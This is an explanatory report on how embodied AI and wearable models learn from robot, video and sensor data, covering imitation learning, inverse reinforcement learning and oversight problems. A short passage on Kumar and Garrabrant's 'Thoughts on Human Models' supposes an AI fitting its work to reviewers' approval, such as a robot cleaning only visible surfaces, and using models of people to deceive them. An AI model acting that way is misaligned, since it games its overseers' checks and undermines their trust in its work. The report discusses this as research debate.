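# Embodied AI that learns from robots, wearables and video of people, and the problems of overseeing it

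## How machines gather data in the physical world and learn from it

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a self-driving car. Unlike a chatbot, which takes in and returns text, an embodied system takes in camera images and joint angles and returns movement. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it at the overlap of classical robots, many of which lack autonomy, and AI agents, many of which lack a body. They admit that the term is partly marketing, since roboticists have worked on these problems for decades.

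*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* defines a robot as an engineered object that can sense itself or its surroundings and have physical effects on the world. A sensor turns something physical, such as light, temperature or acceleration, into numbers. A control system uses those numbers to select the robot's actions. Engineers can write the control system's rules by hand, and many robots use no AI. In embodied AI, the control system usually contains a policy, which is a learned function that turns what the robot senses into its next actions.

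Policies learn largely from demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done by a person or by a robot under a person's control. In teleoperation, a robot follows the movements of a person who controls it, often from a distance. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, compares this to puppeteering, except that a robot's joints leave a precise record of their positions. Egocentric video records a demonstration without a robot. A person does the task with their own hands while a camera on their head or body films roughly what they see. A computer then trains a model by adjusting the numbers inside it, sometimes billions of them, until the model's output comes close to the examples.

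### One minute of washing a cup

The delivery company DoorDash pays couriers to film household chores, according to *DoorDash's New Paid Tasks Turn Couriers into AI and Robot Trainers* (Lung, 2026). For the dishwashing task, couriers must point a body camera down at their hands, scrub and rinse at least five dishes, and hold each clean one steady in the frame for a few seconds.

What a machine can learn from a minute of activity depends on the device that recorded it. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 829 hours of tabletop tasks, such as washing cups, filmed with Apple's Vision Pro headset. The headset takes 30 images a second, or 1,800 a minute, and tracks 25 joints in each hand. To train their models, the Apple researchers reduced the hand tracking to 48 numbers per image: for each hand, three for the wrist's position, six for its orientation and three for the position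 of each of the five fingertips.

A minute of robot data comes from the robot's own cameras and joints. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released 3,553 hours of teleoperation with *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, recorded on a pair of table-mounted arms doing tasks such as loading a dish rack and turning mugs the right way up. The operator moves a matching pair of "leader" arms, and the robot's arms copy them. One camera looks down from above and one sits on each wrist, all recording 30 images a second, and the policy also takes in 14 joint values. The demonstrations in *RoboDojo* (2026), a set of standard tests for robot policies, are instead recorded at 25 images a second, or 1,500 a minute from each camera.

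For *CAPTURE-24* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), 151 people in Oxfordshire wore a wristband that measured acceleration in three directions, 100 times a second. The wristband recorded no images, so they also wore a camera around their necks that took a photograph every 20 to 40 seconds, which the researchers used to find out what they had been doing. One of the most frequent labels in the finished dataset is "preparing meals/cooking/washing dishes", which is too broad to show whether someone was handling a cup.

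Consumer watches discard far more. The watches in *LSM-2* (2025) sample the pulse signal 100 times a second and skin conductance 200 times a second, producing 17 million skin conductance readings a day. The researchers reduced these signals to figures for each minute. *SensorLM* (2025), which used Fitbit and Pixel watches, has 26 such figures, covering heart rate, movement, skin temperature, skin conductance and air pressure. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) gives battery and storage savings as a reason for keeping only the summaries.

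| Device | Images in one minute | Other measurements in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Headset (Hoque and colleagues) | 1,800 | 86,400 numbers for wrists and fingertips |
| Two-armed robot (Allshire and colleagues) | 5,400 from three cameras | 25,200 joint values, at one set per image |
| Research wristband (Chan and colleagues) | None | 18,000 acceleration readings |
| Consumer watch (*SensorLM*) | None | 26 summary figures |

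A recording's size is a poor indicator of how useful it is. Only the robot's recording contains movements that the same robot can repeat. The headset records a five-fingered human hand, which a robot with two-pronged grippers cannot directly copy. This mismatch between bodies is called the embodiment gap. The watch data would be nearly useless for teaching a person or a robot to wash a cup, but it contains information about the wearer's heart and skin that the other two recordings lack.

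### The data loop

*RoboLineage* (2026), which presents software for tracking robot training data, describes a repeating cycle that follows recording. Recordings are reviewed, and those that pass become a dataset. The team trains a policy on the dataset, tests it, and then decides whether to deploy it, hold it, return to an older version or collect more data.

The recording has to be uploaded before any of this can happen, and compression makes it small enough to upload from a home. The Apple collection takes up 2 terabytes compressed, instead of more than 500. At that rate, a one-minute recording at the sink takes up about 40 megabytes instead of 10 gigabytes.

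Filtering removes much of the collected data. Ravi Rajalingam, whose company Objectways buys footage from contract workers, says only about half of it is usable (Yang, 2026, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*). The *RoboDojo* team checked all 1,800 of its robot recordings by hand. Software can do some of this checking, with care. *RoboLineage* reports a test on 500 robot recordings, of which experts had rejected 194. A general image-and-text model that was shown the video directly let 16% of the rejects into the training set, while the full system, which also examined the final state of the scene, let in 2.1%. A recording in which a cup goes back on the shelf dirty has to be excluded, because a policy that copies it will learn to stop too early.

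Labels describe what happens at a given moment in a video, such as a hand picking up a sponge or turning off a tap. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, describes how the startup Memories.ai uses models to caption its footage and label actions, so that a developer can search for one movement without watching hours of film. Rick Zhuang of the chip company Nvidia told Shao that human review remains essential where objects are partly hidden or the boundary between two actions is unclear. Footage of wet hands around a cup presents both difficulties.

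Then comes training. Hoque and colleagues write the function that they want the model to learn as

$$f_\theta(o_{0..t}, s_{0..t}, l) = \hat{a}_{t:t+H}$$

where $o$ stands for the images up to the present moment $t$, $s$ for the body positions so far and $l$ for a description of the task. The output $\hat{a}$ is a prediction of the hands' movement over the next $H$ steps, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The computer compares the prediction with what the person really did, changes $\theta$ slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats; Allshire and colleagues ran 200,000 such steps to train their robot policies. In the Apple experiments a single prediction of the next two seconds ended up about 5 centimetres from the true hand positions on average. Part of that error is harmless, since there are several good ways to move a cup to a tap, but 5 centimetres is also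 enough to miss the handle.

Once deployed, the policy acts on live images without a demonstrator. Allshire and colleagues' policies output 30 target positions at a time, which cover one second of movement. The team can record each attempt at the task, called a rollout, just as it records demonstrations. When their robot struggled to fold a cardboard box, an operator took over and finished the job, which produced new training data. These interventions made up about 30% of the data from the first round and 15% from the second, after the policy had trained on the first round's data.

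A robot's policy may come from the original demonstrations plus several rounds of corrections, and each round makes the policy's history harder to reconstruct. *RoboLineage* describes robotics teams that keep the reasons for each choice in scattered scripts and in experts' memories. If a robot starts putting cups away dirty, somebody has to work out which recordings led to that behavior.

### Why people had to make this data

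Developers of language models started with text that people had already put on the internet for other reasons. No similar collection exists for skilled movement. According to the Stanford review, a typical language model is trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest robot datasets contain at most about a million episodes, each a complete recording of one task.

Goldberg measures the gap in years. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model, while the largest teleoperation dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data. YouTube has some 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry. But the videos don't include motor commands, and software cannot yet recover finger movements from flat images precisely enough. Simulation works well for robots that walk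 or fly but badly for robots that handle objects, because friction and contact are hard to model. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

So someone has to produce the data, which is slow work. Teleoperation occupies a robot and a person for every hour recorded. Much of the labour is not recorded, because someone must reset the scene after each demonstration, for example by making the cup dirty again. Filming people is cheaper. Yang reports wages of between $5 and $20 an hour, and the only equipment is a camera. Robots already in commercial use are another source. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels.

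Data volumes had grown considerably by November 2026. Memories.ai says its network recorded more than 1 million hours of first-person video, or about 114 years, in one month. At that rate, the company would need about 73 years to reach Goldberg's target of 100,000 years. But this comparison overstates the video's value, because the footage lacks the motor commands that Goldberg was counting. His target is also uncertain because it assumes that a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a chatbot. An executive at Micro1, which collects chore videos from about 4,000 people and sells them, told Yang that the field needs "probably billions of hours".

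### The people involved

At least five kinds of people have a stake in the minute recorded at the sink. The owner is the person or company the device belongs to. The wearer carries it. A remote operator controls a robot or steps in when it gets stuck, as staff at the robotaxi company Waymo do. A labeller later views or reads the recording and marks what happened. A bystander is anyone the device records who doesn't own, wear or operate it, such as the flatmate who walks through the kitchen or the coworkers and passersby Shao mentions.

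One person can fill several of these roles. Someone who films their own kitchen with their own phone, for example, is both owner and wearer. In a factory, different people fill the roles. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, India, for $90 a month. She had put on a camera at work for the third time, and she learned from NPR's reporter that the footage would train robots. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. The Oxfordshire study shows that data can be collected on other terms. Its participants gave written consent and could delete photographs at a review session, the labellers took a course that included ethics, and the public dataset contains no images.

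### Three questions of oversight

Overseeing these machines requires finding out whom they record and on what terms, what their models have learned, and what the machines are doing now.

A robot carries its sensors from room to room, so getting consent from the people it records is harder than with a security camera that watches one spot. Perlo and colleagues warn that a robot may gather material for training future models without those people's informed consent.

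Knowing what is in a dataset is not enough to tell what a model learned from it. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) describes a robot that learned to wash plates from 258 demonstrations by one person. The demonstrator deliberately varied the positions of the plate and the sponge, but one version of the policy did not adjust its motions to them. Models also learn things that nobody intended to teach. Allshire and colleagues trained a shirt-folding policy with an anonymous code for each operator in its instructions. The policy finished 8 of 10 shirts when given a skilled operator's code, but only 5 when given the code of a slower, less careful operator, and most of those 5 were folded poorly. Ten shirts is a small sample, but the folds also resembled those of the operator whose code was used.

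Even a good policy can fail during a task. In one of the same team's trials, the robot reached for a plastic bottle, missed it, and continued towards the bin with an empty gripper, although its cameras showed the miss. The policy had given too much weight to the robot's recent movements. A person or program has to monitor the robot as it works to catch such a mistake, because an earlier test score would not have revealed it.

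Robots need closer watching because physical errors are hard to undo. A reader can discard a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but a robot's wrong action has already moved something. Engineers can restore last week's policy in minutes, but that doesn't repair what the robot broke. Rajalingam worries about a robot that tidies a playroom and cannot tell a doll from a baby. Errors also build on one another. The plate-washing task has seven steps, from turning on the tap to turning it off, and each depends on the one before. In *Behavioral Learning of Dish Rinsing and Scrubbing based on Interruptive Direct Teaching*, Wakabayashi, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2024) had a person correct the robot's hands directly while it learned, because it had to learn without splashing water or dropping the dishes.

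## Copying people and inferring their goals, from 1988 onwards

A robot that records a person washing a cup can use the recording in three ways. It can copy the movements, moving its gripper to the tap when the person's hand would go there. It can predict them, for instance to keep its arm clear of a hand about to reach across the sink. Or it can infer the goal behind them, such as having a clean cup. The difference matters most when something changes. If the water is cut off, a robot that copies will hold the cup under a dry tap, while one that has inferred the goal might carry the cup to another sink, provided it can also plan the trip.

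Copying and predicting often share the same mathematics. Hoque and colleagues trained models to predict where a person's hands will go in the next two seconds, and the same output would become a command if engineers sent it to a robot's motors. Goals are harder to infer, because no sensor records why a person moved their hand.

### A van that learned to steer

In 1988 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University presented ALVINN, a small neural network (a model made of layers of simple units, with connections that training strengthens or weakens) that steered a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* describes training this version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, rather than on a person's driving, because collecting enough real images would have been difficult. It drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through the woods on campus. Pomerleau's colleagues had recently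 developed a hand-programmed system that drove the same course at twice that speed, but developing it took them many months, while training ALVINN took half an hour.

Two years later, Pomerleau (1990) introduced a human driver, reporting in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a new version learned to drive in under five minutes from the person's steering. Pomerleau describes the procedure in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The program shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and fed the 960 values to a network with only five units in its middle layer. The network then produced a steering direction. While the person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the program trained the network to match the driver's steering for each image. Afterwards the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top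 speed, including on stretches of road that were not used in training.

Because the person drove well and stayed in the middle of the road, the training images included no examples of how to steer back when the van had drifted towards the edge. Pomerleau made 14 extra copies of each image, shifted left and right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the steering for each so that it led back to the centre. He also kept 200 varied images to train on, because the network would otherwise lose its ability to turn after training on a long straight road.

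### Why small errors grow

Researchers now call this method behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to predict the action a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, training looks for the policy

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]$$

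Here $\pi^*$ is the expert's way of acting, $\ell(s,\pi)$ is a penalty for departing from it in situation $s$, and $d_{\pi^*}$ is the mix of situations that the expert encounters. The trouble comes from $d_{\pi^*}$, because training makes the policy accurate in the situations the expert encountered, but a policy acting on its own soon gets into others.

Suppose a task takes $T = 100$ steps, and the policy errs in a fraction $\epsilon = 0.01$ of the situations in the expert's recordings. Each step that goes wrong adds a penalty of at most 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the expected extra penalty can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$, which here is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, enough for every step to go wrong.

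A policy with a 1% error rate on the expert's recordings can still ruin the whole task. Suppose it is right at 99 of the 100 recorded steps and always wrong at the first one. On its own, it knocks the cup over at once, then spends the other 99 steps in situations that no recording covers. This is the worst case. If the policy instead had a 1% chance of erring at each step and could never recover, it would lose about 37 of the 100 steps on average, which is still far more than the one step you would expect from its test score.

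Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's answer was an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts by training a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then acts, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The algorithm adds these responses to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats. By the end, the training data covers the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

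If a policy has error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$, the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the policy loses about one step instead of all of them. DAgger's guarantee has this form, plus a constant.

The factor $u$ matters a great deal for robots, though descriptions of this result often leave it out. It stays small when the expert can soon correct a mistake. But no expert can undo a dropped glass, and in such cases $u$ can be as large as $T$, which puts the bound back at 100. The two values of $\epsilon$ also measure different things, and 1% error may well be harder to reach in the situations created by a policy's own mistakes than on an expert's tidy recordings. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing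 game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where a crash does no damage. Interventions on real robots produce a similar kind of data.

### Learning the wrong cause

More demonstrations do not fix every failure of copying. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two policies trained to drive from the same recordings. One policy's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other's have the dashboard blacked out. Both do well on the recordings, but only the policy trained without the dashboard drives well on the road. The policy trained with it has learned to brake when the brake light is on, but the light comes on only after braking has begun, so it can't trigger the braking.

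This error, causal confusion, is hard to spot because the misleading signal improves the test score. de Haan and colleagues demonstrated it in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. A policy trained with the printed action predicted the expert's recorded moves more accurately than one trained without it, but played worse. They also cite earlier results from a realistic driving simulation, in which a policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, but needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The figures varied widely between runs.

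The car's recent path misleads a policy because people usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. Repeating the last action is therefore a good guess except in the few frames where something has to change. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Allshire and colleagues' robot made this kind of mistake when it missed the bottle.

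Ordinary clutter can have the same effect. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every training example but fails once somebody moves the bowl.

To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, so 20 inputs give more than a million candidate explanations of the driver's behaviour. The algorithm narrows these down either by letting some candidate policies drive and scoring the results, or by asking the expert about situations where the candidates disagree. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses the demonstrator's gaze to steer training towards the parts of the image that mattered to the person. All these methods add evidence that is missing from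 the recorded images and actions.

### Working backwards to a reward

To explain behaviour by its goal, researchers usually write the goal as a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

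Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by characterising every reward function under which an observed way of acting is the best one. In the derivation that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives his students, the condition is that for every situation $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

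$P$ gives the chance that an action leads to the next situation $s'$, and $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the total reward the person can expect from there if they keep acting as observed. The observed action $\pi(s)$ must lead to an expected total reward at least as high as any alternative would.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because both sides are zero. A person who cares about nothing could do anything, including wash a cup. So the condition never narrows the possibilities to a single goal, and every practical algorithm needs another rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

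*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform almost as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, without recovering that reward. A robot could use this method to wash dishes nearly as well as a skilled human dishwasher, but the method doesn't show what that person would do in a kitchen with different equipment.

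Real people also fail to act optimally, and a rule that requires perfect choices breaks down on their data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by letting better choices be more likely instead of certain. In the simplest case, the probability that a driver takes route $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{R(\xi')}}$$

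where $R(\xi)$ adds up the rewards along the route, usually negative ones for time and effort. If two routes have rewards of −10 and −11, the model expects the driver to take the better one 73% of the time. If the gap grows to 3, the figure rises to 95%. Training adjusts how much each feature of a road counts, such as its type or number of lanes, until the model's routes contain the same average mix of features as the real ones. Many distributions would match those averages, and this one has maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes as little as possible beyond them.

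In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), the same researchers fitted a model of this kind to more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. The model predicts the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination itself from the first part of a trip. Because it models goals, it can infer that a driver who has just passed the turning for the airport is probably not going there, even if it has not seen that trip before. Such models raise privacy questions because they can predict a destination the driver never stated.

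### Why behaviour alone cannot settle goals

Maximum-entropy models assume that people tend to choose what is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without this assumption. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and different pairs of reward and planner can produce the same actions.

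Someone who always chooses tea over coffee might value tea at 1 and coffee at 0 and pick the option with the higher value, or value tea at −1 and coffee at 0 and pick the one with the lower value. A rational planner with reward $R$ and an anti-rational planner with reward $-R$ make identical choices in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish them. The taxi model has the same ambiguity. Its predictions stay the same if the sign of every reward is flipped and drivers are assumed to favour worse routes, because the two minus signs cancel in the exponent.

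Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, doesn't work here and may favour a wrong answer. Adding two minus signs makes an explanation barely more complicated. And a true account of a person has to include their habits, biases and lapses, so it is much longer than a false account in which they are perfectly rational and wanted exactly what they did.

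Nobody building a kitchen robot will seriously consider that its owner hates everything they choose, but milder versions of the problem are common. Someone who leaves dishes in the sink overnight may like to wash up in the morning, or may put it off every evening and regret it. The recordings could be the same in both cases, but a helpful robot would act differently in each.

One reply is that a robot may not need to know the whole reward. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which differences between reward functions remain unresolved given various kinds of data, and which of those affect what a system does with the result. Doubling every reward, for example, never changes which action is best. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a person always walks round a rug, they may be protecting the rug or avoiding the draughty side of the room. A robot can follow the same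 path without knowing which, but the reason matters once somebody moves the rug. The analysis also assumes that the type of planner is known, which Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour cannot reveal.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed another approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the person as a partner instead of just someone to observe. The person and the robot play a game with a shared reward that only the person knows. The robot then has a reason to ask and to hold back when unsure, and the person has a reason to teach, perhaps by demonstrating differently from how they would act alone.

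Asking people what they want helps in practice, but their answers are also behaviour that a robot has to interpret. It has to assume that people know what they want and say so truthfully, and no recording can prove that. Answers can also mislead a robot about causes. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a system learned rewards from people's choices between pairs of recorded attempts. The system confused causes with coincidences even when it had many of these choices.

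Recent robotics papers apply a practical version of the cooperative idea. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes robots that treat a partner's intention as a hidden state and test it gently, for example by tilting a shared object to see how the person responds. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot chooses actions that will lead people to reveal their goal. It starts with a list of candidate goals and a bank of realistic ways to pursue each one. The method relies heavily on that list, which rules out in advance the strange explanations that make the general problem unsolvable, but if the person's real goal isn't on it, the robot can only pick the nearest wrong one.

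A robot can also try to help a person without settling on what their goal is. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) studies a robot that cannot observe which of several goals a person holds and aims to empower the person by widening what they can achieve. In a kitchen, such a robot might clear the worktop instead of guessing the recipe.

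### Whether machines should model people at all

Some researchers doubt that machines should even try to work out what people want. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued this in 2019 about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *Thoughts on Human Models* uses the term "human models" for anything that learns human values from what people say, do or approve of, and also for systems that imitate other aspects of human thought or behaviour, which, read literally, includes ALVINN.

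One of their arguments is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has learned what people approve of. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport network, and the plan looks good to its reviewers. If the AI has no model of people, the plan probably looks good because it is good. If the AI has learned what people approve of, it may have fitted the plan to the reviewers, so their approval is weaker evidence that the plan is good. A cleaning robot trained on its owner's ratings might similarly learn to clean only the surfaces its owner can see.

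Manipulation is the other worry, because a system with a detailed model of people's beliefs already has most of what it needs to deceive them. Kumar and Garrabrant ask for more research into systems that work without human models, but they do not conclude that everybody should give up such models, and they accept that avoiding them looks difficult. Part of the difficulty is that a system learns about its overseers from being overseen, so a developer who kept an AI ignorant of people would have to give up much of the human feedback that could make it safer.

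Robots face a more immediate problem, because they share space with people who move. In *HARP-Bench*, Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps a robot to know what a person is doing. They built 37 simulated tasks in which an animated person gives the robot a cue, does part of its job, interrupts it, or works on something unrelated nearby. They ran two versions of the same motion planner. Both received the locations of the objects, but only one also received the person's position, when the person's actions began and ended, and what the robot should do next as a result. The version with this extra information never hit the person, while the other did so in 29.9% of episodes.

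| What the person does | Informed planner | Uninformed planner | π0, a learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a cue | 99% | 38% | 16% |
| Does part of the task | 99% | 54% | 16% |
| Interrupts | 100% | 0% | 9% |
| Works nearby on something else | 98% | 97% | 31% |

The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task without touching the person. The last row complicates the case for modelling people, because the uninformed planner succeeded in 97% of episodes where the person was simply working nearby, and so hit them in at most 3%. Nearly all its collisions happened when the person's actions changed the robot's task. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from knowing the person's intentions and how much from knowing where they were standing, because the informed planner received both.

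These results support giving robots a narrow model that covers only where people are, what they are handling and which part of the job they have finished. A robot can avoid its owner's hand without modelling what the owner believes or will approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant's concerns apply mostly to models that include those things. However, the model may not stay narrow if developers train one large network on everything people do and let it learn whatever helps.

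### What robot policies represent

Learned policies did much worse than the informed planner. Of the four that Zhou and colleagues tested, π0 had the highest overall success rate, 19%, but it hit the person in 20.7% of episodes. The policy with the lowest collision rate, 10.2%, finished only 10% of its tasks. Between 60% and 66% of failures came from poor handling of objects or from not recovering after the person had changed something. Fewer came from outright misreadings of the person, such as choosing the wrong object.

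π0 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which is a policy built on a model of images and text that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Several teams have tested whether such policies pick up on what a person near them intends. An, Yang and Katzschmann (2025), in *Robotic Assistant*, trained one to pick up whichever of two cubes a person pointed at. During training it also had to predict the position of the person's hand and the colour of the chosen cube, which was meant to push it towards learning the intention. It read its training partner's pointing accurately. With a new person it completed the task of picking up the cube and passing it over once in ten trials, and in the other nine it failed to recognise which cube the person meant. The policy had learned one person's way of pointing, and the researchers compare it to a dog that obeys only its owner.

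*Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later had more success, with a robot that helped a person assemble a small chair. The robot had to see whether the person had started on the seat or the back and hand over the matching bolts and tools. A VLA called π0.5, trained first on general manipulation and then on 100 demonstrations of this task, completed all ten attempts, although the person was not the one in the training data. A policy without the general training could handle only one of the two assembly orders.

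The VLA sometimes offered a tool before the person had reached for it. Xu and colleagues traced this to the way such policies plan in chunks, here of 16 steps at ten steps a second. When a demonstration image is recorded just before the partner holds out a hand, the 1.6 seconds of robot movement that follow it already include the handover, so the policy learns to associate handovers with a person who isn't ready. Facing a motionless partner for five minutes, a version that carried out 12 steps before processing a new image began a handover too early about seven times. When the team made the policy favour movements that stayed near its usual waiting positions, this dropped to zero, though each figure comes from only two trials. The change also slowed its response to real requests from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

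Some systems write down the goals they infer. *MindPower* (2025) prompts an image-and-text model to write what a person in a video believes and wants before choosing an action. This written reasoning is easy to inspect, but the action may not depend on it. The prompt also requires the model to say that the robot wants to help the person, so readers can't learn anything about the model from that statement.

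Spoken or written instructions make it easier to test whether a policy uses what it represents, because the experimenter knows exactly which goal the policy received. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed four policies in familiar simulated scenes and asked for a different object from the one they had learned to fetch there. All four went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. The team then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a model's internal numbers, on two of the policies. The probes could identify the newly requested object almost perfectly, even though this information had little effect on what the robot did.

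This looks like the same problem as the brake light. If a scene always comes with the same task, a policy can score well by recognising the scene and ignoring the instructions. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a policy without instructions. That policy succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received them.

Changing an internal representation and watching the result gives stronger evidence than a probe. *GazeVLA* (2026) introduces a policy that predicts an intention and then acts on it. In a fruit-picking task, editing the predicted intention to specify a different fruit made the robot reach for that fruit. The predicted intention is the robot's own, learned from human data, so the result doesn't show that the policy can infer the intentions of a person beside it.

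A policy that follows instructions also needs to recognise when nobody has given one. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six trained policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six moved in every episode, and five completed some task that nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. Their behaviour cloning data contained no examples of waiting for an instruction, because a demonstration starts when the task starts and ends when it is done, and some teams also delete the moments when the robot stands still. Jang and colleagues added such examples and retrained one of the policies three times, each from a different random starting point. None of the three resulting policies completed a task when the instruction was blank or meaningless, but only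 one reliably kept its arm still.

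## Wearables, from step counts to general models of the wearer, 2009 to 2026

A model trained on watch data can learn only about the people wearing the watches. Fitbit began selling a clip-on step counter in 2009. By 2026, Google researchers had trained one model on data from five million wearers and adapted it to predict 35 things about a person, including age, diabetes, depression and whether they have a job. A watch can't measure any of these directly, so the model predicts them from patterns in movement, pulse and skin measurements.

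### How a signal becomes a step, a heartbeat or a sleep stage

An accelerometer measures acceleration in three directions, and walking produces a regular series of peaks in its signal. A step counter filters out movements much slower or faster than walking and counts the peaks that remain. A counter worn on the wrist can count extra steps when the wearer chops vegetables, and can miss steps when the wearer pushes a pram because the wrist stays still. *RelCon* (2024) trains a model on raw motion signals from 87,376 people in an Apple study, cutting the signals into windows of 2.56 seconds. At 100 readings a second in three directions, each window holds 768 numbers.

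To find the pulse, a watch shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs some of the light, so the returning signal changes slightly with every beat. This technique is called photoplethysmography, or PPG. Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models*, describe how software on Google's watches finds the peaks in this signal and measures the intervals between them. Intervals of 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds average 813, which is about 74 beats a minute. Heart rate variability describes how much neighbouring intervals differ, and one common measure of it is

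$$\sqrt{\frac{(850-800)^2+(790-850)^2}{2}} \approx 55 \text{ milliseconds}$$

If the software misses one beat, the last two intervals merge into one of 1,640 milliseconds and the result jumps to 840. Google's software therefore removes outliers and records what percentage of each five-minute window contained usable intervals.

Two electrodes on the back of the watch measure skin conductance, which depends on sweat. People sweat under stress, but also in a hot kitchen. The Google watches take these readings only while the wearer is awake and not exercising. A separate sensor measures skin temperature every ten seconds.

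Identifying sleep stages from a watch takes more guesswork. Sleep laboratories record brain activity, and *A Foundation Model for Wearable Movement Data in Mental Health Research* (2024) describes SleepFM, a model trained on 585,000 hours of laboratory recordings. A watch can't record brain activity, so Google's software uses movement, heart rate and heart rate variability to estimate whether the wearer is awake or in light, deep or REM sleep. Google's largest model takes those estimates as inputs, so a mistake about deep sleep can affect a prediction about depression.

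### Filling in hidden signal

For years, engineers built a separate classifier for each task. To detect running, they trained a program on recordings that people had labelled as running. Narayanswamy and colleagues point out that the labelled recordings usually came from only tens or hundreds of people, that each program could do only one job, and that the much larger supply of unlabelled data went unused.

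Their Large Sensor Model, or LSM, learns mostly from unlabelled data. It is a wearable model, meaning a general model trained on signals from many people's devices and then adapted to particular predictions. Each training example is a grid of 26 signals over 300 minutes. The computer hides 80% of the grid and trains the model to fill in the hidden part by minimising

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

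where $M$ is the set of hidden values, $x_i$ is a true value and $\hat{x}_i$ is the model's guess. The data supply the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. To guess a hidden heart rate from a visible step count, the model has to pick up how the two move together.

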